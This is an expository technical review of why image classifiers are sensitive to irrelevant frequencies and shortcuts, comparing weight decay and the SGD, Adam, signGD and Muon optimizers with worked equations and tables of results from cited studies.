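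Such measurements depend on which directions are chosen. In the network, the median margin is 27.9 for a random three-dimensional subspace and 102 for a random three-dimensional subspace of the nuisance directions. The first is smaller because almost any random subspace partly overlaps with the useful direction. Similarly, measuring the margin over a whole frequency band can miss an insensitive direction if the band also contains sensitive ones.

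### Margins follow the data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins on real images within small blocks of neighbouring frequencies. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were much more even, which suggests that the network used features across the whole spectrum.

The pattern could come from the data or from a built-in preference of convolutional networks. To find out which, researchers reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that the lowest became the highest, and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins also reversed, though not perfectly, becoming small at high frequencies and large at low ones. On CIFAR-10 the margins had varied little across frequencies to begin with.

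The networks could still learn the reversed images. Accuracy was unchanged on MNIST and fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10. It fell by 8 points on ImageNet, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped training early to save computing time. The networks' sensitivity to frequencies therefore depends strongly on which frequencies contain the useful features.

The low-pass version of CIFAR-10 is a more direct test of the theory, because three quarters of its frequencies are zero-variance directions. The DenseNet trained on it had large margins at all the missing frequencies. A network trained on the original images developed similarly large margins after brief further training on the low-pass images, and its accuracy on the original test set was still 90.8%. If the weights along zero-variance directions were frozen, this further training could not have removed the network's sensitivity to the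 missing frequencies.

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet to classify both low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 57% accuracy on the high-pass ones. They then continued the training with only low-pass images. Accuracy on high-pass images fell to 10%, which is chance level, and the margins at high frequencies became large. The network lost the ability to classify high-pass images even though that ability had not harmed its accuracy on low-pass ones. When they added the high-pass images back to the training set, accuracy on them recovered to 59%.

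Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, concludes that deep classifiers have "a strong inductive bias towards invariance to non-discriminative features". In other words, standard training tends to produce networks that ignore features that do not help distinguish the classes.

However, a large margin does not prove that a direction carries no signal. The MNIST networks have large margins at high frequencies, although a network can classify digits almost perfectly without the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may be ignoring useful information. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, use redundant frequencies extensively. Whether a network uses a redundant signal therefore seems to depend on the dataset, and the invariance experiments do not explain why.

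### How could the theory and the experiments both be right?

Melamed and colleagues proved that two-layer networks keep their random initial weights along zero-variance directions, and their experiments with fully connected networks were consistent with this. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, however, found almost no sensitivity to directions without signal. At least three differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

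In the synthetic experiment, the inputs vary along the 99 nuisance directions, so training can reduce the weights there. The experiment is a fairly clean test of this explanation, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a fully connected network without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. But the explanation cannot account for the low-pass results, because the training images there do not vary at all along the missing frequencies.

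**Shared filters.** A convolutional network has no separate weight for each frequency. Consider a row of pixels and a filter that multiplies each pixel by $b$, multiplies both its neighbours by $a$ and adds the results. If the row is a wave $\cos(\omega j)$, where $j$ is the position of the pixel, the filter multiplies the wave by

$$b + 2a\cos\omega.$$

A uniform row has $\omega = 0$, and a wave that changes sign at every pixel has $\omega = \pi$. Suppose the training images contain only the frequencies 0 and $\pi/3$, and the loss is lowest when the filter multiplies them by 1 and 0.75. Then $b + 2a = 1$ and $b + a = 0.75$, so $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$. The filter therefore multiplies the highest frequency, $\pi$, by $b - 2a = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, although no training image contains it.

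Sharing does not always have this effect. If the loss is lowest when the filter multiplies both training frequencies by 1, then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the highest frequency passes through unchanged. So low-frequency images can determine how a filter responds to high frequencies without making it ignore them.

Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about filters. They argue that a filter whose neighbouring weights are similar suppresses high frequencies, at least in the first layer, which receives the image itself. Adversarially trained networks tended to have such smooth filters. Smoothing the first-layer filters of an ordinary network without retraining it raised its accuracy under a strong attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by more, from 86% to 63%. The experiment did not test whether shared filters make a network insensitive to frequencies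 missing from its training images.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, so each training step shrank any weight that the loss did not affect. They also used momentum, which combines each gradient with earlier ones and here makes the steps about ten times as large. With their learning rates, 50 passes through the training set would shrink such a weight by a factor of more than 10,000. Weight decay alone could therefore have removed the leftover initial weights in the networks trained from scratch on low-pass images.

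Weight decay is a less convincing explanation for the network that lost its ability to classify high-pass images. If that network's further training used the same settings apart from a lower learning rate, weight decay would have shrunk an unused weight only by a factor of about 4. Shared filters may have contributed, but no experiment separated the two effects. Repeating the low-pass experiment without weight decay, and with both fully connected and convolutional networks, could separate them.

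Ma and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, and those trained with SGD still hardly responded to high-frequency band noise. This suggests that weight decay is not always necessary for insensitivity. Networks with the same convolutional design did respond to the noise when trained with Adam or RMSProp, so shared filters do not guarantee insensitivity. Both findings concern random noise and frequencies that probably carry some signal, so neither directly tests the theory.

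### Differences between datasets

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, restricted an adversary to one DCT frequency at a time and measured the network's accuracy under each attack. High-frequency attacks were more successful against ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, while low-frequency attacks were more successful against those trained on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. Many early experiments on frequencies used only CIFAR-10, which gave the impression that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency noise.

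This difference does not seem to come from the type of network or the size of the images. Maiya and colleagues found that the frequencies that most affected a network's output during an attack followed similar patterns for two types of convolutional network and for shrunken ImageNet pictures. Most of their attacks limited the largest change to any pixel, which allows some of the perturbation to spill into other frequencies. Attacks that limited the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length do not have this problem and gave similar results.

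They also trained networks on images with some of the frequencies in one band randomly removed, and tested them on normal images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect on accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, then, the low frequencies seem almost as redundant as the high ones. But the random removal may exaggerate this redundancy, because a network can still learn from the 10% of the band that remains in each image.

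Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies in their published map. The map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, which are the lowest 8% of the spectrum for images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, because a network can be sensitive to most of this range and still ignore the much larger number of higher frequencies.

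In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its training method and architecture as well as on the dataset. They measured sensitivity by splitting the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image into frequencies.

### Margins after adversarial training

Adversarial training can make a network less sensitive to changes in directions other than those it mainly perturbs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased the margins of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of all at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, this happened even though the perturbations added during training were mostly low-frequency.

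They reproduced this effect with synthetic data. Along one direction, the two classes alternate at twelve positions spaced 10 apart, so separating them requires a complicated boundary. Along another direction, the classes are shifted slightly apart, so a single straight boundary separates them. The network relied almost entirely on the alternating pattern when the shift was smaller than 0.2, and only on the shift when it was larger than 0.5. It classified the test data perfectly in both cases. A small change to the training inputs can therefore change which of two redundant features a network uses.

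They suggest that adversarial training similarly hides some features from the network, which then becomes insensitive to the frequencies that carried them. This lowers accuracy when the features are useful. Their DenseNet's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 93% to 83%, while its accuracy under perturbations of length 1 reached 55%.

Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added noise of length 8 that contained only very low frequencies, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

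Maiya and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not always shift a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies. They found this shift on CIFAR-10, but networks trained on TinyImageNet and ImageNet were already more sensitive to low frequencies before adversarial training, which made them more robust across the spectrum. This is compatible with the margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reported. If margins are already largest at high frequencies and also grow the most there, networks remain most sensitive to low frequencies.

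### Comparison with human vision

People recognise objects from a narrower range of frequencies than networks do. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people and 76 networks, including vision transformers, to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories such as "dog" and "car". They converted the photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast and added random noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each band, they estimated how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%.

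If a little noise in a band is enough to prevent recognition, the observer must depend on that band. An observer's channel is the range of frequencies it depends on. The human channel was about one octave wide, as earlier studies had found for recognising letters and simple striped patterns. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide and extended to both higher and lower frequencies. Noise at frequencies that only a network's channel includes can therefore mislead the network without affecting a person.

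The comparison shows that recognising objects in 16 broad categories does not require such a wide range of frequencies. The extra frequencies may still carry signal that the networks use and people can't see, such as the faint high frequencies from which Yin and colleagues' network classified ImageNet.

Whether a narrower channel would make networks more robust is less clear. Among the adversarially trained networks, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the channel together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust, but they also found that adversarial training widens the channel while increasing robustness. Others found that adversarial training lowers sensitivity to high frequencies, which is compatible with a wider channel if the channel expands mainly towards low frequencies. A network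 with a wider channel can also tolerate more noise at every frequency than one with a narrower channel, because the width describes only how sensitivity is spread over the spectrum.

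## Does the choice of optimizer matter?

Networks with the same architecture and almost the same test accuracy can differ in their sensitivity to noise, depending on the optimizer. In Ma and colleagues' band-noise test, networks trained with SGD soon stopped responding to the noise as its frequency rose, while those trained with Adam or RMSProp did not. Adam and RMSProp rescale the gradient separately for each weight, which can make a linear model sensitive to a frequency that is absent from the training images. But this rescaling can also help a network learn useful features that it would learn poorly with SGD, and in later experiments on shortcuts, networks trained with Adam often did better.

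### The update rules

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $w$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Gradient descent takes the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$. SGD does the same but estimates $g$ from a small random batch of training examples.

Sign gradient descent (signGD) uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient $g$ and updates the weights by $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by exactly $\eta$, however small that gradient is.

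RMSProp divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of $v$, a running average of that entry's past squares. Adam does this too, but it also replaces the gradient itself with a running average $m$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If both averages include only the current gradient and $\zeta$ is zero, the fraction becomes $g/|g|$, which is the sign of $g$. SignGD is therefore Adam or RMSProp without memory. It works poorly for training deep networks, but it is simple enough to analyse, so Ma and colleagues use it in place of the other two.

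### How sign steps move an irrelevant weight

Take a row of three pixels. Its three frequencies have the patterns $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-2,1)/\sqrt6$. Suppose the third is zero in every image, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the errors in the weights on the first two. The gradients for the three pixel weights are

$$A + B, \qquad A, \qquad A - B, \qquad\text{with } A = \frac{\sigma_0^2 e_0}{\sqrt3}, \quad B = \frac{\sigma_1^2 e_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

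The inner product of this gradient with $(1,-2,1)$ is $(A+B) - 2A + (A-B) = 0$, so gradient descent never changes the irrelevant weight. An update that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries can change it. If $A$ is positive and larger than $|B|$, all three signs are positive, and the inner product of $(1,1,1)$ with $(1,-2,1)$ is still zero. But if $B > A > 0$, the signs are $(1,1,-1)$. Their inner product with $(1,-2,1)$ is $1 - 2 - 1 = -2$, so each step moves the irrelevant weight by $2\eta/\sqrt6$, or about $0.82\eta$.

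The gradient had no component along the irrelevant frequency because its three entries had exactly the right proportions to cancel along it. Taking signs destroys those proportions, so starting at zero keeps the irrelevant weights at zero under gradient descent but not under signGD.

In the three-frequency experiment of Ma and colleagues, with variances 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, true weights 5, 10 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weights start at 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02. With the exact gradient, signGD goes through three phases:

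| Steps | Changes to the three pixel weights | Remaining error, first frequency | Remaining error, second frequency | Irrelevant weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–112 | up, up, up | 3.1 | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| 113–641 | up, up, down | about 0 | 2.5 | −4.3 |
| 642–819 | up, alternating, down | about 0 | about 0 | −4.3 |

At first $|A|$ is 0.029 and $|B|$ is 0.018, so all three pixel weights rise together. After 112 steps $|A|$ has fallen below $|B|$, and the irrelevant weight starts to grow. It stops growing when the error at the first frequency reaches zero. From then on, the sign of $A$ flips at every step, and the changes to the irrelevant weight cancel. The weight doesn't return to zero because the loss does not depend on it.

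The experiment estimated each gradient from 1,000 random examples, and gradient descent, signGD, Adam and RMSProp all reached a standard risk close to zero. The adversarial risk was 1.146 times as high for signGD as for gradient descent. The squared norm of the true weights is $25 + 100 = 125$, so this ratio implies an irrelevant weight of about $\sqrt{0.146 \times 125} = 4.3$, which agrees with the calculation. Adam's errors at the first two frequencies closely followed signGD's, and its irrelevant weight also grew until the error at the first frequency began to oscillate.

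If $|A|$ is initially larger than $|B|$, as it is here, and the weights start near zero, the irrelevant weight ends up at about

$$\sqrt3\;\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}\;|w_1^*|,$$

where $w_1^*$ is the true weight on the second frequency. If $|B|$ is initially larger, the irrelevant weight ends up at about $\sqrt2\,|w_0^*|$. Ma and colleagues assume that the second frequency has less than a third of the variance of the first, as is plausible for photographs. Under this assumption, the two formulas allow signGD to raise the adversarial risk by at most about 29%. The effect in three dimensions is therefore modest. Ma and colleagues found no general solution for more dimensions, so the example does not tell us how large the effect is for an image with thousands of frequencies.

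The effect also depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. If it stored one weight per frequency instead of one per pixel, the gradient for the irrelevant weight would be zero, and signGD would not change it. For the same reason, signGD does not change the weight of a border pixel that is always black. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal, both weights receive the same update at every step, so their difference stays fixed. SignGD changes the weight along an irrelevant direction only if that direction combines several pixels whose gradients differ.

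### The comparison on seven datasets

Ma and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. They used no weight decay or batch normalisation, chose the learning rate by accuracy on held-out images, and averaged the results of three networks for each optimizer. The robust accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies under random noise, $\ell_2$-bounded adversarial perturbations and $\ell_\infty$-bounded adversarial perturbations. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, which have about a hundred classes each, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

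| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, Adam | Robust accuracy, SGD | Robust accuracy, Adam | Robust accuracy, RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 99.1% | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.2% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 85.4% | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1% | 96.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
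| Caltech101 (objects) | 86.0% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 89.4% | 89.8% | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

SGD has the highest robust accuracy on every dataset, although Adam is slightly more accurate on unaltered images in six of the seven. The exact size of the gap in robust accuracy means little, because Ma and colleagues chose the perturbation strengths for each dataset to make the gaps similar.

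Much of the difference between SGD and Adam comes from random noise. On CIFAR-100, the average is 55.65% for SGD and 45.25% for Adam. The gap is 18 points under random noise and 6 or 7 under the adversarial perturbations. In the band-noise test, SGD did better than Adam in the higher bands but not in the lowest.

SGD is not always best under very small adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations of length 0.1, top-1 accuracy was 28.9% for the RMSProp networks and 28.5% for the SGD networks. Adam and RMSProp can also fail in different ways. On Caltech101, strong noise reduced top-1 accuracy to 9% with Adam and 33% with RMSProp, but adversarial perturbations of length 1 reduced it to 44% with Adam and 11% with RMSProp. An explanation that treats both optimizers as versions of signGD cannot account for this difference.

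Adding momentum to SGD made little difference to its robustness on most datasets, so the absence of momentum does not explain why SGD is more robust. SGD also did better on a dataset of spoken words. With batch normalisation, SGD's lead under random noise on CIFAR-100 shrank to between one and two percentage points, so that lead depends partly on the design of the network. SGD kept a clear advantage under adversarial perturbations, with 34% accuracy compared with 28% for Adam when the perturbations had length 0.1.

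The choice of optimizer also explains only a small part of the networks' fragility. In networks without batch normalisation, adversarial perturbations of length 0.3 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 16% after training with SGD and from 91% to 11% after training with Adam. Switching from Adam to SGD therefore recovers about 5 of the 80 points lost.

### Do Lipschitz bounds explain the difference?

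In a linear model, the norm of the weights limits how much a perturbation can change the output. The corresponding quantity for a network is its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in the output per unit of change in the input. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so Ma and colleagues computed an upper bound by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. On all seven datasets, the bound was lower for networks trained with SGD than for those trained with Adam or RMSProp, which Ma and colleagues take as an explanation for SGD's greater robustness.

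The size of the difference in the bounds is a poor guide to the size of the difference in robustness:

| Dataset | Bound, SGD | Bound, Adam | Bound, RMSProp | Robust accuracy of SGD minus that of Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.21 | 12.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.83 | 8.12 | 5.11 | 10.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.81 | 28.70 | 37.75 | 5.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.41 | 41.87 | 41.71 | 10.4 points |
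| SVHN | 22.65 | 30.45 | 28.31 | 3.5 points |
| Caltech101 | 18.53 | 26.20 | 45.84 | 16.4 points |
| Imagenette | 23.99 | 28.55 | 27.11 | 8.7 points |

On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is only 4% higher than SGD's, but its robust accuracy is ten points lower. On SVHN, Adam's bound is 34% higher, but the gap in robust accuracy is only 3.5 points. On SVHN and Imagenette, Adam has a higher bound than RMSProp but is slightly more robust.

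Such mismatches are to be expected for two reasons. First, the bound can be far above the true constant, because the input that one layer amplifies most is usually not what the previous layer produces. Second, even the true constant does not determine robustness. Doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles its Lipschitz constant but changes none of its predictions, on clean or perturbed inputs. Robustness depends on the constant relative to the gap between the highest score and the next. The bound also covers all input directions at once, so it cannot show that the extra sensitivity lies in irrelevant frequencies.

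### Experiments that favour Adam

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which SGD uses too few features. One class forms a cluster on the left of the plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the middle and one below. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster because the vertical position also carries some signal.

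Vasudeva and colleagues analysed two-layer ReLU networks with unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. With gradient descent, every neuron ends up pointing left or right, so the network's output doesn't depend on the vertical position and the decision boundary is a straight line. With signGD, both coordinates of a neuron's weights change by the same amount at each step, however small the vertical gradient is. The neurons that raise the score of the class on the right therefore end up pointing diagonally up or down, and the boundary bends. They prove that, under certain conditions on the clusters, such a bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight one. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and the ordinary logistic loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 points higher.

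The differences were larger for networks trained on data with shortcuts. In one experiment, every 0 in the MNIST training data had a small red patch in the corner, and every 1 and 2 had a green patch. When the colours were swapped in the test images, the network trained with Adam had an accuracy of 86% and the one trained with SGD had 66.6%. The SGD network's predictions matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

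In another experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues used images with an MNIST digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it in 95% of the training images. They divided the test images into four groups by digit and vehicle. Accuracy in the worst group was 14% with Adam and 1% with SGD, so both networks relied heavily on the digit. When they retrained only the last layer on data with groups of equal size, worst-group accuracy rose to 85% with Adam and 71% with SGD. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the vehicles, but the Adam network had learned more.

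Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on two standard image datasets with shortcuts and two text datasets. In a further test with 50 binary inputs, the label depended on a complicated rule involving eight of them, one other input was a shortcut, and the remaining 41 were unrelated to the label. Adam reached 98% test accuracy and SGD 90%, so the irrelevant inputs did not prevent Adam from doing better. However, each of these inputs varies and has its own weight, so the test does not reproduce the case where signGD moves the weight on an empty frequency.

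### The ranking depends on the strength of the shortcut

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that SGD can also be better at avoiding shortcuts. Their main subject is Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Where signGD gives individual weights steps of equal size, Muon does something similar for a whole matrix of weights. It decomposes the gradient matrix $G$ into perpendicular components with strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, called singular values, and then approximately sets all nonzero strengths to 1:

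$$G = U S V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad U V^\top.$$

In a two-layer linear network that starts with very small weights, gradient descent learns the strongest component of the task first. The time it needs to learn a component of strength $s$ is roughly proportional to $1/s$. A simplified version of Muon learns all components at the same rate, so after time $t$ it has learned $\min(t^2, s)$ of a component of strength $s$.

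Suppose the useful feature has strength 4 and a shortcut has strength 1. At $t = 1$, simplified Muon has learned all of the shortcut and only a quarter of the useful feature. Gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the shortcut as the useful feature, so for a while it uses almost only the useful one. If we swap the strengths, gradient descent uses almost only the shortcut for a while, when Muon already uses both features.

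Dragutinović and colleagues tested this prediction with a convolutional network and MNIST digits. They added one lit pixel to every training image, in a different position for each digit, so that the network could read the label from either the pixel or the digit. They then recorded the highest accuracy the network reached during training on digits without the extra pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon overtook SGD when they made it brighter. At the default brightness, SGD also did better than Adam.

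On images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the SGD network mostly followed the digit at the default brightness, even after 100 passes through the data, whereas the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. The last hidden layer of each network contained information about both the digit and the pixel, so the choice of optimizer affected how much weight each feature received, not whether the networks detected it. The ranking also changed with brightness when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, with Adam and Muon both doing worse than SGD when the pixel was faint and better when it was bright.

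### How both sets of findings can hold

The results are compatible because Adam, RMSProp and Muon all speed up learning where gradients are small, which helps if those gradients belong to a useful feature and does harm if they belong to a shortcut. In the experiments of Vasudeva and colleagues, the shortcut is easy to learn and the useful feature is harder, whereas with a faint pixel the shortcut is the weaker feature.

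High frequencies in photographs are another case, because SGD learns the weights on them slowly. Adam may learn these weights sooner, which would let the classifier use the signal at those frequencies and become slightly more accurate, but also make it more sensitive to noise. This would explain the band-noise results even if Adam put no weight on frequencies without signal. It would also fit Adam's slightly higher test accuracy in six of the seven comparisons.

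Ma and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish this explanation from their own, because their upper frequency bands probably carry signal. One could distinguish the two explanations by removing a band from all training images, training networks with each optimizer, and then adding noise only in the missing band. If the networks trained with Adam still responded more strongly, they could not have learned that response from signal in that band.

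The studies also measure different kinds of robustness. Swapping the colour of a patch is a large change to one feature, and a network that also uses the digit can withstand it. Random noise and adversarial perturbations change thousands of values slightly, and a network that uses more of the faint features is more exposed to these changes. One network can therefore be more robust than another to a changed shortcut but less robust to noise.

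### Weight decay, AdamW and Muon

Ma and colleagues trained without weight decay, but many people use AdamW, a version of Adam that multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, separately from the rescaled gradient. This shrinkage removes irrelevant weights under ordinary gradient descent but does not necessarily do so with sign steps.

In the sign version of AdamW, a step increases the size of a weight by at most $\eta$, and the decay reduces it by $\eta\lambda|w|$, so no weight can settle at a size above $1/\lambda$. Vasudeva and colleagues cite Xie and Li's proof that, under some conditions, AdamW converges to a solution that satisfies the optimality conditions for minimising the loss subject to a limit on the size of the largest weight. This preference differs from one for the smallest $\ell_2$ norm.

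The three-frequency example shows how much the difference can matter. The table lists three sets of pixel weights that all have zero standard risk.

| Solution | Pixel weights | Largest weight | Irrelevant weight (absolute value) | Adversarial risk relative to the most robust solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest $\ell_2$ norm | 10.0, 2.9, −4.2 | 10.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Where signGD ends without decay | 8.2, 6.4, −5.9 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 1.15 |
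| Smallest possible largest weight | 7.6, 7.6, −6.5 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.27 |

Adding weight to the irrelevant frequency makes the three pixel weights more equal, which lowers the largest one. With $\lambda = 0.13$, no weight can settle above 7.7, and every exact solution within that limit has an irrelevant weight of at least 5.5. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the limit is 100. All three solutions fall within it, so the limit alone does not determine the irrelevant weight. This calculation is for sign steps in a linear model, and AdamW in a deep network may behave differently.

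The experiments with weight decay do not settle the question either. In the pixel test, Dragutinović and colleagues used Muon with a weight decay of 0.1, and the model still relied on the faint pixel. They also trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes, some of them backwards. Transformers trained with SGD could continue sequences with a step size missing from the training data, but those trained with AdamW, or with Muon at a decay of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, could not. SGD also failed when they changed the loss function or added standard transformer components. Neither test measures sensitivity to irrelevant frequencies. Vasudeva and colleagues leave to future work how weight decay affects the features that Adam learns.

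## How do shortcuts differ from features without signal?

Putting weight on a shortcut lowers the training loss, whereas weight on a zero-variance direction has no effect on it. A network therefore learns a shortcut from its training data, but keeps any weight it started with on a zero-variance direction because the data doesn't change it. Either problem can make a network that does well on ordinary test images fail on others. Shrinking the weights removes the leftover ones but can strengthen a shortcut.

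### Learning the position instead of the shape

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to classify by position, whereas a person would have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, because the moons were smaller. The training images don't indicate which of these rules is the intended one.

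"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images from the training distribution but fails on images from other distributions. A classifier with large leftover weights on a direction without signal also fits this definition. The paper's definition of a shortcut feature is narrower because the feature must help the classifier on test images from the training distribution, and a border pixel that is always black does not.

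In a linear model that starts at zero, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the weight on feature $x_i$ is $-\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]$. The first training step therefore gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label in the training data, including a shortcut whose correlation may not hold elsewhere.

### Why a penalty on large weights can favour a shortcut

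Suppose the labels 1 and −1 are equally common and a model has three inputs. The true feature always equals $0.1y$. The shortcut equals $y$ in 95% of the training images and $-y$ in the other 5%. The third input is zero in every image. With a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, the best weights on the true feature and the shortcut are

$$w_{\text{true}} = \frac{0.019 + 0.1\lambda}{0.0019 + 1.01\lambda + \lambda^2}, \qquad w_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{0.9\lambda}{0.0019 + 1.01\lambda + \lambda^2},$$

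and the best weight on the empty input is zero for any positive $\lambda$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on the empty input | Size of the true feature's contribution to the output | Size of the shortcut's contribution | Prediction when the two disagree | Margin when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial value | 1.00 | 0 | Correct | At most 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.31 | Correct | 0.15 |
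| 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | Wrong | 0.50 |

The true feature is faint, so it needs a weight of 10 to produce an output of 1, while the shortcut needs a weight of only 1. A penalty on squared weights is therefore a hundred times as large for the true feature as for the shortcut at the same output. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.002, the model follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree, so it is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and on every image in which the shortcut is reversed.

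The same model is harder to attack with small perturbations. A perturbation of length 0.2 can change every prediction of the model without a penalty, but it can't change any prediction of the model with $\lambda = 0.01$. Relying on a shortcut can therefore make a model more robust to small perturbations, even if it makes the model less robust in another sense.

### Shortcuts in high-dimensional regression

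Bombari and Mondelli analysed the same problem with many features. Each input has a true part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part, such as the background of a photograph, which correlates with the true part. To measure the model's reliance on the spurious part, they replace the true part with one from an unrelated input. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the label that originally went with the spurious part.

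In the example above, this covariance is $0.9\,w_{\text{shortcut}}$. It is 0 without a penalty, 0.67 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.07 for $\lambda = 10$. At $\lambda = 10$ the model still follows the shortcut whenever the features disagree, but the covariance is small because all the model's outputs are small. The covariance can therefore understate a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that linear regression without a penalty has an expected covariance of zero if there are enough examples to determine all the weights. As the penalty grows, the covariance first rises and eventually falls. Their upper bound on the covariance grows with the largest variance of the spurious part along any direction. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, and found that the model relied less on the background when they spread the variance of the backgrounds more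 evenly across directions before training.

Choosing the penalty that performs best on ordinary test data does not solve the problem. Under certain conditions, including plentiful data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where the covariance is positive and still rising. The shortcut improves predictions as long as boats in the test images also tend to have blue backgrounds.

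Wide nonlinear models can rely on shortcuts even without an explicit penalty. For a random features model with $D$ inputs, $n$ training examples and many more random features than examples, Bombari and Mondelli prove that training without a penalty gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}\,\frac{D}{n}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the linear coefficient in the Hermite expansion of the activation function, and $\tilde\mu^2$ is the sum of the squares of the higher-order coefficients. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the common tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious part. With a nearly linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model relied on the spurious part almost not at all.

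### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple decision rules even when more complicated ones would work as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A single threshold is enough if one class has positive values and the other negative ones, while classes that alternate in five bands require four thresholds.

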